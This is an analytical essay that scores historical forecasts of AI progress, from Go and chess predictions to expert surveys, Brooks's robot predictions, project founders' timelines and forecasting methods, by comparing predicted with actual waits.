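Two months after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, or even longer. There were good reasons to expect difficulty, since Go has far more possible moves than chess and nobody knew how to write a formula for who was winning. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, so the ratio of predicted to actual time is 100 ÷ 19 = 5.3.

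Seventeen years later, a leading specialist's estimate was proportionally no better. In May 2014, Wired magazine asked Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, when a machine would beat a top professional without a head start. Coulom said maybe ten years, and added that he did not like making predictions. It took two, so the ratio of predicted to actual time was 5. He was not an insider in the sense used for AGI, because his program only played Go, but he certainly knew the problem well.

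Chess took four times as long as Simon and Newell forecast. Go took a fifth of the time Hut forecast, which is a slightly larger error. Not every Go forecast was too late, since the one in Japan's Fifth Generation plan was too early. Hut's and Coulom's remarks became well known because AlphaGo proved them wrong, so they are no more representative of opinion than the founders' most quoted lines.

Neither of them foresaw the combination of search and neural networks. Coulom had helped develop a method of searching by playing out many random games. DeepMind added neural networks, which learned from human games and then from self-play to suggest a few promising moves and judge who was ahead. The search then worked through the consequences. Dreyfus had described human chess in almost these terms in 1965, as "zeroing in" on part of the board and then "counting out" the possibilities. He suggested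 that a person who zeroed in and had a machine to count out would be a formidable opponent, and AlphaGo did both on digital computers.

### The fellows' survey and Kapor's bet

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked the fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence, defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty fellows answered.

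| Answer | Share | Implied date | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% | By 2026 | Nobody chose it, apparently rightly |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 2026 to 2041 | Open |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | After 2041 | Open |
| Never | 25% | None | Not refuted |

Etzioni added the last two groups together and reported that 92.5% of the fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. The answers don't fully support that, since someone who expected it in 26 years had to choose the same option as someone who expected it in 500. The question was also about superintelligence, a much higher bar than AGI, so even Brockman's claim that the AGI era had begun doesn't make the fellows wrong. But if superintelligence arrives in the next 15 years, more than nine in ten of them will have been wrong.

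Mitch Kapor's 2002 bet against Kurzweil has a clearer test. Three judges will each interview a computer and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank high enough for humanness against the three people. Kapor argued that a machine without a body or a human life would give itself away under that much questioning. He loses if a machine passes before the end of 2029 and wins if none has by then, and the $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Had a machine passed in 2026, his ratio would have been at least 27 ÷ 24 = 1.1, a small error by either camp's standards.

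### Robots

Skeptics' claims about robots have held up better. In his 1973 report, James Lighthill blamed much of AI's disappointing progress on the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. He was right about the methods, including those of the chess programs of the time, which he put at the level of an experienced amateur, though faster computers later got around the problem in chess. In the BBC debate, he called the general-purpose robot a mirage but gave no date. Fifty-three years later, nobody sells a robot that can do most of the physical jobs a person can, so his claim has not been refuted.

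Rodney Brooks has been more willing to give dates. He built humanoid robots at MIT in the 1990s and co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of predictions about AI, robots, self-driving cars and spaceflight, and promised to score it every year until 2050, when he will be 95. Some items have a deadline, most say "no earlier than" a certain year, and a few say "not in my lifetime". He often gave separate dates for a laboratory demonstration and a product, which prevents many later arguments about whether a prediction came true.

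Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that the list had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, which he found ironic, since many readers in 2018 had thought him a pessimist. Some of the scores that matter most for AI are these:

- **Home robots.** He expected no laboratory demonstration before 2026 of a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He was right.
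- **Conversation.** He expected a talking assistant with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and marked himself too optimistic. A more lenient judge might pass him, since chatbots could by then recall earlier conversations.
- **The next big thing.** He said that something would succeed deep learning as the accepted big idea in AI between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published papers on it. He counts language models as the fulfilment, while admitting that he had no idea it would be them. They are deep learning, however, as his own description of their many-layered networks makes clear, so he was right about the excitement and probably wrong about the technology.

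In summer 2026, Brooks settled seven more predictions before their dates and left 19 open (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). The seven include his claims that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, and none would carry packages from a van into a house. He will probably be right about both, but a fair scorer should wait for the date, especially when scoring their own predictions.

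Brooks predicted that before 2032 no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose where to get in and out. In 2025 Waymo was running such a service in five major cities. He keeps the prediction open because people at Waymo can send instructions to cars that get stuck, so he doesn't consider the cars truly driverless. Yet in the same post he agreed to count them when scoring a different prediction, that no such service would reach fifty cities before 2028. Counting them makes that prediction a little less likely to come true, but he still thinks it will. If Waymo's cars count when scoring the fifty-city prediction, they should also count when scoring the first one. In that case he allowed at least 14 years for something that took at most seven, a ratio of at least 2.

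A strict definition makes any "no earlier than" prediction more likely to be scored as correct, and a loose one does the same for insiders' deadlines. Brooks is still among the most useful skeptics on record because he wrote down enough detail for others to dispute his scoring. His newer predictions will be harder to score. For example, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands until after 2036, but he would need a measurable standard in place of "pathetic" for others to check this.

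### Was the method wrong, or every method?

Skeptics are often said to have been right that a given method would fail but wrong to infer that no other method would soon succeed. The scores support the first claim better than the second.

| Skeptic | Methods of the day | Date | Impossibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960, on translation | Right | None given | Wrong, except for machines that can't learn |
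| Taube, 1961, on translation | Right, for weak reasons | None given | Wrong |
| Dreyfus, 1965, on language | Right | "Near", no year | Wrong as written, right if limited to explicit rules |
| Dreyfus, 1965, on chess | Wrong about search | "Near", no year | Never quite claimed |
| Levy, 1968, on losing a match | No separate claim | Right | None claimed |
| Levy, 1973, on stronger programs | Right about the slow progress | At least 1.7 | Wrong about a champion |
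| Lighthill, 1973, on robots | Right | None given | Not refuted |
| Hofstadter, 1979, on chess | No separate claim | None given | Wrong |
| Penrose, 1989, on mathematics | No separate claim | None given | Not refuted for understanding, wrong for finding proofs |
| Hut, 1997, on Go | Right | 5.3 | None claimed |
| Kapor, 2002, on the Turing test | No separate claim | Open | None claimed |
| Coulom, 2014, on Go | Right about his own method | 5 | None claimed |
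| AI fellows, 2016, on superintelligence | No separate claim | Right for ten years, otherwise open | Not refuted |
| Brooks, 2018, on robots and taxis | No separate claim | Mostly right, at least 2 for taxis | Open |

Skeptics who said "not within ten years" were usually right, though Coulom is the clear exception. Most of those who were wrong had said "never" or had made predictions several decades ahead. If Dreyfus had written that no program would handle ordinary language by 1990, he would have been right by more than thirty years. Taken literally, the second half of the summary is therefore too harsh.

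Skeptics deserve only modest credit for denying short timelines, since "not yet" was usually the easy answer. The cases where they underestimated progress come from the few fields where the event they doubted has since happened. A skeptic who says that robots will never care for the elderly cannot be proven wrong until robots do so.

In each case where a skeptic's forecast was far too late, the missing piece was something other than the method the skeptic had criticized. Chess mainly needed more speed, translation needed learning from huge amounts of text, and Go needed a combination of two existing techniques. Bar-Hillel came closest to identifying such a piece in advance when he said that a good translator would have to learn. He did not say how long it would take to build one, and his argument gave no basis for an estimate.

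## Which claimants and institutions were most often wrong

Insiders' predictions were mostly too early and long-range skeptics' too late, but within each camp some kinds of people or organisations may still have judged timing better than others. There is little data to test this, because sorting the main dataset's predictions since 2000 by occupation leaves groups of 6 to 16 predictions.

### The misread column

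Armstrong and Sotala reported in 2012 that experts and non-experts made similar predictions about when AI would arrive. In their comparison, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive.

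Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala's published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. It had eight columns for how each person had reached a date, such as a causal model or a philosophical argument. One column, "expert authority", apparently meant that the date rested only on an expert's judgement, whether the forecaster was that expert or a non-expert relying on one. Exactly 62 entries had this label and 33 did not. Sotala suggested that he and Armstrong must have read the column as a list of experts.

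So an expert who gave an argument could count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted experts could count as an expert. Ben Goertzel, who had run two AGI projects, was classed as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the *Life* reporter, was classed as an expert. Five people, including Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared in both groups. Grace counted only about ten obviously doubtful labels, plus 30 that were doubtful for other reasons, so the column does track expertise, but too loosely to show that experts are no different from anyone else.

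Some of the 2012 paper's findings still hold. Predictions that rest only on the predictor's authority look much like the rest, though this probably means little, since the same person may give reasons on one occasion and omit them on another. Predictions also commonly differ by fifty years, so many of them must be far off whenever AGI arrives.

The resemblance between failed and current predictions doesn't depend on the misread column either, but it arises partly because some early predictions couldn't be plotted. Before the 1990s, nobody in the dataset predicted a wait of more than fifty years. Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012) explains that early doubters tended to call AI impossible, which left no date to plot.

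The error has outlived its correction. Sarma and colleagues were still quoting the original finding in 2026.

### AGI researchers, other researchers and everyone else

AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by what they worked on, which is a better test of expertise. The medians in this table are for predictions made since 2000. The shares come from a new analysis that Armstrong supplied for Grace's correction.

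| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong gave no counts, but his percentages for 10 to 25 years fit 7 of 13 AGI researchers, 6 of 22 other AI researchers, 7 of 15 futurists and 1 of 8 others. Those totals are too large for the period since 2000 alone, so he must have included older predictions.

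The gap between the two kinds of researcher, 54% against 27%, is less solid than it looks. Randomly shuffling the labels on those 35 predictions would give the AGI researchers seven or more of the 13 in the 10-to-25-year window about one time in nine. However, the medians differ in the same direction, and AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found that AGI researchers predicted earlier dates at every level of optimism. The difference ranged from about five years between the most optimistic members of each group to at least sixty between the least optimistic.

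If AGI arrived in 2026, the futurists' median prediction was four years too late, the AGI researchers' was seven, the other AI researchers' was 25 and everyone else's was 75. If it hasn't arrived, we don't yet know which group was closest, but the AGI researchers will have been closer than the other AI researchers if it comes before 2042, halfway between their medians. So the people closest to the work now look more accurate than their colleagues and far more accurate than outsiders, which is the opposite of the 2012 verdict.

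The mislabelled column explains part of the reversal. The rest arises because AGI had not arrived by 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could only check whether experts' dates differed from other people's and from dates that had already failed. A typical AGI researcher's guess looked just like the failed predictions of the 1960s, and it was reasonable to treat that as a bad sign.

AGI researchers' good result since 2000 could come from repeating a habitual prediction at the right time. If AGI arrived in 2026, someone who always says "twenty years" would get a wait ratio (predicted wait divided by actual wait) of 0.30 for saying it in 1960 and a perfect 1 for saying it in 2006, without having learned anything in between. Forecasters who could see AGI coming would have shortened their predicted waits by about a year for every year that passed. In AI Impacts' dataset, the correlation between the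 date of a prediction and the length of the predicted wait was +0.13, so if anything the waits grew slightly. This is a weak test, because most of the predictions fall within twenty years of one another.

Survey evidence also makes it hard to credit expertise. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted when they expected high-level machine intelligence, but where they had been undergraduates did. Those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America in 74. It's hard to think of anything students learn about AGI in only one of these regions that would justify a 44-year difference.

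Outsiders do not consistently predict later dates than insiders. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh 2017) found that experts in robotics and AI typically expected human-level performance decades later than non-experts did. The "others" in AI Impacts' dataset were six people who had chosen to comment publicly on the date of AI, so they are not a representative sample of the public.

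### Dates just before death

A popular cynical theory is that people expect AGI just before they die, in time for it to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and each forecaster's date matched the year he or she would turn seventy. Kelly heard this story from Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data.

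Two tests of AGI predictions found almost no sign that forecasters place AGI near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala examined 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, before or after. An earlier count found 6 of 37 (16%). If the gaps between predicted date and expected death were spread evenly over sixty years, about 17% would fall within that ten-year window by chance.

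AI Impacts looked instead at whether older people predicted shorter waits. If everyone expected AGI when they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20, and the correlation between age and wait would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017. Its square, about 0.03%, is the share of the variation in waits associated with age. A few predictions of AGI centuries away could hide a weak pattern in this correlation, but they would not affect the count of 12 in 55, so the two tests compensate fairly well for each other's weaknesses.

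The law may still hold for mind copying, where Maes reportedly noticed it. A copied mind could outlive its body, while a machine that matches human intelligence would not directly save anyone from death. The failed test is therefore evidence against one kind of wishful thinking, the hope of escaping death. It does not show whether founders' timelines are skewed by wanting to see the project finished or by needing investors to believe that it will be.

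### Optimists who join the field

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to spend their careers on it. This could make AGI researchers more optimistic than others, even if they knew no more than anyone else.

In an invented example, 100 students all know the same facts about AI but differ in temperament. They fall into five equal groups, which expect AGI in 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 years. The sooner they expect it, the more likely they are to go into AI, and the most hopeful of those choose to work on AGI itself.

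| Expected wait | Students | Go into AI | Of these, work on AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 years | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| 40 years | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 80 years | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 160 years | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| **Median wait** | **40 years** | **20 years** | **10 years** |

A survey would find a median of 20 years among the 25 who went into AI and 10 years among the seven AGI researchers, even though nobody changed their mind after joining. The median among the 75 who stayed out is still 40 years, because losing a small group of optimists hardly changes a large population. If journalists then interview mostly AGI researchers, the typical published estimate will be 10 years.

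AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes this argument and finds that the groups' predictions fall in the expected order. The gaps, which it treats as a rough upper limit on the bias, are about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. It notes that real expertise could produce the same gaps.

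The example also shows why selection can't settle who is right. If the true wait turns out to be 10 years, the AGI researchers were the only accurate group, purely because of who joined. Someone who accepted AI Impacts' estimate and added 20 years to the AGI researchers' median of 2033 would have predicted 2053. If AGI came in 2026, that correction would have increased the error from seven years to 27. Selection is a reason to stop treating the insiders' agreement with one another as evidence, but a listener needs other evidence to judge whether they are too optimistic.

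### Public statements and surveys

AI Impacts estimated that people predict later dates for AGI in surveys than in public statements. It based this estimate on seven pairings of similar kinds of people, counting Kruel's interviews as two of the seven.

| Survey | Median in survey | Median in similar statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews, AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 | +11 years |
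| Kruel's interviews, AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 | −2 years |
| AGI conference, 2009 | 2040 | 2033 | +7 years |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2050 | 2033 to 2062 | In range |
| Klein | 2050 | 2030 to 2062 | In range |
| Dartmouth anniversary, 2006 | 2056 | 2051 to 2062 | In range |
| Bainbridge | 2085 | 2062 | +23 years |

In the four pairings that give a single difference, survey dates are later than statement dates by an average of just under ten years. But the largest difference is shaky. It compares Bainbridge's respondents with the "others" and uses 2062 as the others' median, while AI Impacts elsewhere gives 2101 for the same group's predictions since 2000. With 2101, Bainbridge's survey is 16 years earlier than the statements, and the average of the four falls to zero. Adding or dropping a single entry can move a median of six people that far. Kruel's interviews are also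 a poor test because they appear on both sides of the comparison. Surveys probably do give later dates than statements, as the arguments about who chooses to speak suggest, but these pairings are only weak evidence of it.

A much larger gap opened in October 2026, when an investor's annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 Prediction Be Scored?"; Lee, 2026) reports that a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had given a median forecast of 2050 a few months earlier. The panel defined AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of human experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The investor's report gives no definition, so some of the 23-year gap may come from different ideas of what counts as AGI.

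Surveys give a fairer picture of opinion, but that doesn't necessarily make their dates more accurate. The median in Müller and Bostrom's survey was between 2040 and 2050. In 2016, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey estimated 45 years, or 2061, with a 10% chance of nine years or less, for a standard stricter than AGI. Even allowing for that stricter standard, if AGI has arrived, the dates the AGI researchers volunteered were more accurate than any of these.

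Survey answers also change with the wording. Grace and colleagues got an answer of 45 years when they asked about machines that could do every task, and 122 years when they asked another group about machines that could do every job. The respondents probably had no settled view, since they also gave different dates depending on whether the question fixed the year or the probability, and nobody had any reason to lie about that. Peter (2017), in *Do AI Experts Exist?*, suspected that researchers were telling funders that the problem was solvable within a career and telling voters that their jobs were safe, but that seems unlikely in a confidential survey. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the same series, the median moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives the 2023 sample as 1,714, so a small sample can't explain the change.

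### When expert judgement works

Tetlock's study of political forecasts found that experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. Armstrong and Sotala considered this alongside other research on when experts can be trusted, which suggests that they do well at tasks that are repeated, can be broken into parts and give quick feedback. Predicting when AGI will arrive has almost none of these features. The only clearly favourable feature they found was that everybody expects some error. Tetlock also found that the better forecasters kept closer to the evidence and were less rigid about theory. That would have been a useful warning to the founders, but they died decades ago and it is hard to score them on it now.

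AI researchers do somewhat better on tasks that come closer to those conditions. The 2016 survey also asked about narrow milestones, such as folding laundry. Levermore (2023) judged that the researchers' answers implied nine milestones would be met by early 2023, and that ten had been. Their Brier score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time, but their dates were not systematically too early or too late. Lengthening every predicted wait by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and shortening the waits by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29.

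More recent comparisons mostly find that experts underestimated the speed of AI progress. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting events such as elections and wars. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across four AI benchmarks, the experts gave the results that later occurred an average probability of 24.6%, while the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%.

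Across all 38 settled questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group beat a simple forecast of no change, or one that current trends would continue. This fits Tetlock's finding, except on the AI benchmarks, where predicting no change would have been the worst forecast of all. That prediction did well overall because most of the questions concerned rare events or slow trends.

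Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were the only group that was generally too optimistic. Todd estimates that what company leaders promised within six months took six to 18, a wait ratio between 0.33 and 1. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. It had settled only five forecasts by September, and four were misses, three of them by heads of AI companies. The two results are compatible because Todd treats a promise that comes true a year late as nearly right, while the ledger counts it as a miss. The ledger also aims to collect the loudest claims.

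The order of the groups' timelines isn't fixed, either. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did and nine years earlier than the public did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two has so far not shown whose AGI date to believe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. People can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores will lead to.

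### What the projects had in common

Only about ten organised attempts in the record to build general AI, or a large step towards it, have reasonably clear terms and outcomes. Ratios below that depend on when AGI arrived again use an assumed arrival date of 2026.

| Project and year of claim | Main source of money | Size | Seeking money at the time | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI project, 1963 | US military | One large grant | Yes | 0.16, as reported later |
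| Fifth Generation, 1982 | Japanese government | About 40 researchers at first | Unclear | 0.36 for Go, 0.67 for dictation |
| Cyc, 1984 | Company consortium | Unclear | No | 0.26 at most |
| CAM-Brain, 1996 | Research laboratory | Small group | Hoped for a national project | 0.38 on size alone |
| Singularity Institute, 2000 | Nonprofit | One or two developers planned | Yes | 0.77 at most |
| Webmind, 2001 | Private investors | 45 people on AI at its peak | Yes | 0.04 to 0.14 |
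| Novamente, 2007 | Little outside money | Three full-time staff | Yes | 0.26 |
| Blue Brain, 2009 | Largely public | Later part of a €1 billion plan | Probably | Below 0.67 |
| DeepMind, 2011 | Investors, then Google | Small in 2011 | Probably | 1.13, or open |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Private backers | $1 billion committed | No | No date given |

**Need for money.** The company with the worst ratio was going bankrupt when it published its date. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent, so a founder who needs both has a motive to predict an early date. But Lenat already had a consortium's backing when he gave Cyc ten years, and he was wrong by about as much as Goertzel was when he was asking for money for Novamente. DeepMind was a young company that still had to find investors, and Legg's date may turn out nearly right. Needing money may make a bad forecast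 worse, but people clearly make bad forecasts without that need.

Institutions are also subject to a selection effect, like the one among students. Backers seldom pay for a machine that will be ready in forty years. Founders who think it will take that long either find another reason to ask for support or never start, so most projects that exist have founders who promised something sooner.

An organisation's size has no visible relationship to the accuracy of its timeline claims. A billion-euro programme and a group with three full-time staff both gave dates that were too early, and Webmind did worse with 45 people than Novamente did with three.

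Almost every predicted date came from a project's founder or chief designer. The closest thing to an exception is the Fifth Generation project, where a committee set the targets. It partly succeeded on hardware and failed on intelligence, but one such case is too few to show that committees do better.

Few if any founders appear to have been penalized for missing a predicted date. Webmind ran out of money and closed before its deadline. Lenat's project continued for decades after its ten-year schedule ended. The Fifth Generation project drew criticism but was not cut short. When funders did punish the field, as with the 1966 cuts to machine translation, careful researchers lost funding along with careless ones.

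The few forecasters who faced a penalty for being wrong provide only weak evidence that penalties improve accuracy. McCarthy and Michie had money on their chess bet against David Levy, and they still got a ratio of 0.48. The *State of AI Report* puts its reputation at risk by scoring its own predictions every year. Lee gives last year's result as two hits, five partial hits and three misses, and the report then predicted AGI without defining it.

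### Own machine, or anyone's

Seven of the ten projects gave dates for something they meant to build themselves: Stanford, the Fifth Generation, Cyc, CAM-Brain, Webmind, Novamente and Blue Brain. The clearest pattern is that all seven set dates that were too early for the parts that required intelligence, or for building a brain. None of the seven has a ratio above 0.67. Legg, by contrast, was asked when anybody would reach human level.

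People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Armstrong and Sotala cite a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross for it, and add that managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take if they aren't directly involved. A person with a plan tends to picture its steps going as intended. Goertzel's claim in 2001 that his engine was three-quarters finished is a good example of this. An outsider, who has no plan to picture, is more likely to think about how similar projects went.

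Two founders predicted dates both for their own projects and for the wider field, which allows a better comparison because the same person made both predictions. Goertzel's 2007 dates have a ratio of 0.26 for Novamente and 0.68 for computer science as a whole. De Garis's date for his own machine was far too early, and his date for AGI from anyone was too late if AGI has already arrived.

Neither case is clear-cut. If Novamente had succeeded in 2012, computer science would have too, so Goertzel's two dates are consistent only because he attached different conditions to them. De Garis was describing two different machines. Two people are also a very small sample, even if their cases point the same way.

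A similar pattern appears among the field's founders, which suggests that it isn't limited to one decade. McCarthy's reported goal for his own laboratory has a ratio of 0.16. General forecasts from the period did better, ranging from 0.25 for Simon and Newell's chess prediction to 0.85 for Minsky's "within our lifetime".

### What cannot be separated from period

The effect of a project's funding source is hard to separate from the effect of its date. Military and government projects did badly, small companies did worse, and rich private laboratories did best. But military grants belong to the 1960s, national programmes to the 1980s, small start-ups to the years around 2000, and laboratories with billion-dollar backing to the 2010s. Each later group made its predictions closer to 2026, so the same twenty-year guess would have scored better with every change of funder. The private laboratories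 also had deep learning, which was not available to anyone in 1963.

The advantage of AGI researchers has the same problem, because AI Impacts has no early group with that label to compare with the later one. If the label covered everyone who had ever tried to build general intelligence, it would include McCarthy, Lenat and Goertzel in his Webmind years, and the group would look much less accurate.

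The contrast between forecasts for one's own machine and forecasts for anyone's holds up better, because it appears within single periods and among forecasts by the same person. But the two kinds of forecast also differ in length. The founders in the table gave their own machines one to ten years, while forecasts for the field as a whole mostly ran from ten years to more than fifty. Short forecasts were bound to fail in every decade before this one, whoever made them, so the founders' closeness to their own designs may have misled them less than their ratios suggest.

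## Which technical approaches and kinds of argument misled

A forecaster's method may explain the error better than the forecaster's identity. Most of the scored claims rest mainly on one of four kinds of reasoning: extending an early success, counting the work left in a design, projecting computer speeds, or plain intuition. Each depends on a premise that forecasters usually left unstated. The sorting is rough because people mix their methods. Armstrong and Sotala point out that Kurzweil groups biological evolution and technology into one trend, builds a causal model around it, and feeds in Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. The main evidence that the result is accurate is Kurzweil's own expertise.

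### Extending an early success

In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, predicted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. He pointed out that three years earlier most experts had thought no program like his would exist by 1960. His forecast failed. Even if the 1996 computer proof of the Robbins conjecture counts, though the conjecture belongs to algebra, the wait was 36 years instead of the predicted 3, a ratio of predicted to actual wait of 0.08.

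The success was also smaller than it sounded. W. Ross Ashby, a leading researcher, praised the program for a proof that "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years have failed to notice". Dreyfus found that the theorem, which states that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, had been proved the same way by Pappus in about AD 300. Newell, Shaw and Simon were similarly quick to generalise. In 1958 they wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would fulfil their predictions about theorems and music. They based this partly on a chess program they had not finished debugging.

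Bar-Hillel named the first-step fallacy, which a 1982 Fortune article quoted by Muehlhauser described as mistaking a simple program that works for the first step toward useful machine intelligence. People who make this mistake assume, without saying so, that the remaining problems will be like the first ones. In machine translation, Bar-Hillel recalled, researchers solved many problems in the first year and felt that a working system was close, but they had solved the easy ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

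An early success is a poor basis for predicting a date because it doesn't show whether the same approach can solve the remaining problems. Dreyfus mocked the idea that any movement towards a goal is progress, since the first man to climb a tree could then claim progress towards the moon. But an early success isn't evidence that the approach will fail, either. Chess programs became world-class largely by doing the same kind of search on much faster machines.

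### Counting the work left

Cyc had the most careful timetable of any project in the record. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, started from a one-volume encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. One person encoding a paragraph a day, 200 days a year, would need 150 years to finish, so fifteen people could do it in ten years.

The weak point was the common sense that the encyclopedia left out. In autumn 1985 each article required dozens of new common-sense entries. The team guessed that after the first few thousand articles, only about one new entry would be needed for every ten articles, because the basics would already have been entered. If 27,000 articles remained, that meant 2,700 more entries. At two dozen per article, the total would have been 648,000.

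Ten years later, Lenat reported in *CYC* (1995) that the project had taken a person-century of effort and that its staff had written about a million common-sense statements by hand. In 2016, after 31 years, its builders called it ready for work (MIT Technology Review, *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*). Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the 40-year total at 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The labour is 13 times the original estimate, although that estimate covered only the people typing in the encyclopedia.

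Lenat and colleagues said they would rethink the whole Cyc project if they could not encode one example of each of about 400 kinds of article within a few years. But they planned to respond to most other failures by doing more of the same work, with more staff or better tools. If Cyc did not improve the expert systems connected to it, they wrote, they might have to wait until it was nearly full size. This was the project's most important test, and waiting made it almost impossible to fail until most of the money was spent.

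Anyone who counts the remaining work assumes the design will work once it is complete. Goertzel assumed this too when he called Webmind's engine three-quarters finished. Both projects could measure how much they had built, but that is different from how much intelligence they had produced.

### Computer speeds and plain guesses

Hardware forecasters assumed that suitable programs would exist by the time computers were fast enough. In 2003 a machine reached Moravec's first estimate of the brain's computing power, but nobody had a program that would make it intelligent. Armstrong and Sotala call this argument "Moore's law hence AI" and object that it works only if the forecaster has shown that AI requires no new insights, which many forecasters had not done.

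The hardware trend itself was sturdier. Armstrong and Sotala considered whether Moore's law would have held if history had gone slightly differently, and judged that it mainly needed a market economy and no major catastrophe. Kurzweil relied on a much broader claim, which data on microchips can't support. As Fisher and Severini explain, he accepted that growth in any single technology levels off, but argued that a successor always takes over, a pattern he traced back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang.

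People who simply guess a date assume that knowing a subject well gives them a sense of when advances will come. Good prefaced his 1978 date with "for what it is worth", and within eight years he had moved it by sixteen years. Listeners could not tell which new fact had changed his mind or which would change it again.

The ratios below assume that AGI, where it matters, arrived in 2026.

| Main reasoning | Scored claims | Wait ratio |
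|---|---|---|
| Extending an early success | Gelernter on number theory, Simon and Newell on chess, Minsky's "generation" | 0.08 to 0.51 |
| Counting the work left | Webmind, Cyc, CAM-Brain, Markram's brain | 0.04 to 0.67 |
| Hardware extrapolation | Moravec in 1988 (if 2010 was his date for AGI), Yudkowsky in 1996, Vinge | 0.58 to 0.91 |
| Plain intuition | Good in 1959 and 1962, Armstrong in 2007 | 0.25 to 10.5 |

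Hardware extrapolation looks best, but its users had the advantage of writing mostly in the late 1980s and 1990s and looking a few decades ahead. Someone who said "thirty years" in 1993 without calculating anything would have scored as well as Vinge.

A fairer test is to apply Moravec's method to 1961, when Minsky thought an IBM 704 with more memory might just possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. The 704 could do about 12,000 additions a second, nearly a billion times fewer than the 10¹³ operations a second that Moravec estimated for the brain. At his growth rate of a thousandfold every 20 years, the gap would take about 60 years to close, giving a date of about 2020, which is much better than Minsky's "generation". This shows that the method had some merit, but the founders could not have used it because nobody in 1961 had Moravec's brain estimate or growth rate.

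### Steady work and new insight

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is progress through hard work and money, from insight, which requires an idea that nobody has had yet. People can schedule grind tolerably well. Release dates for video games, for example, are often too optimistic but seldom absurd, even though much of the work is creative. Insight is much harder to schedule. Mathematicians rarely tried to predict when someone would settle the then-unsolved Riemann hypothesis, even though they knew exactly what they had to prove. Predicting an insight about intelligence is harder still, because researchers do not know what the missing idea concerns.

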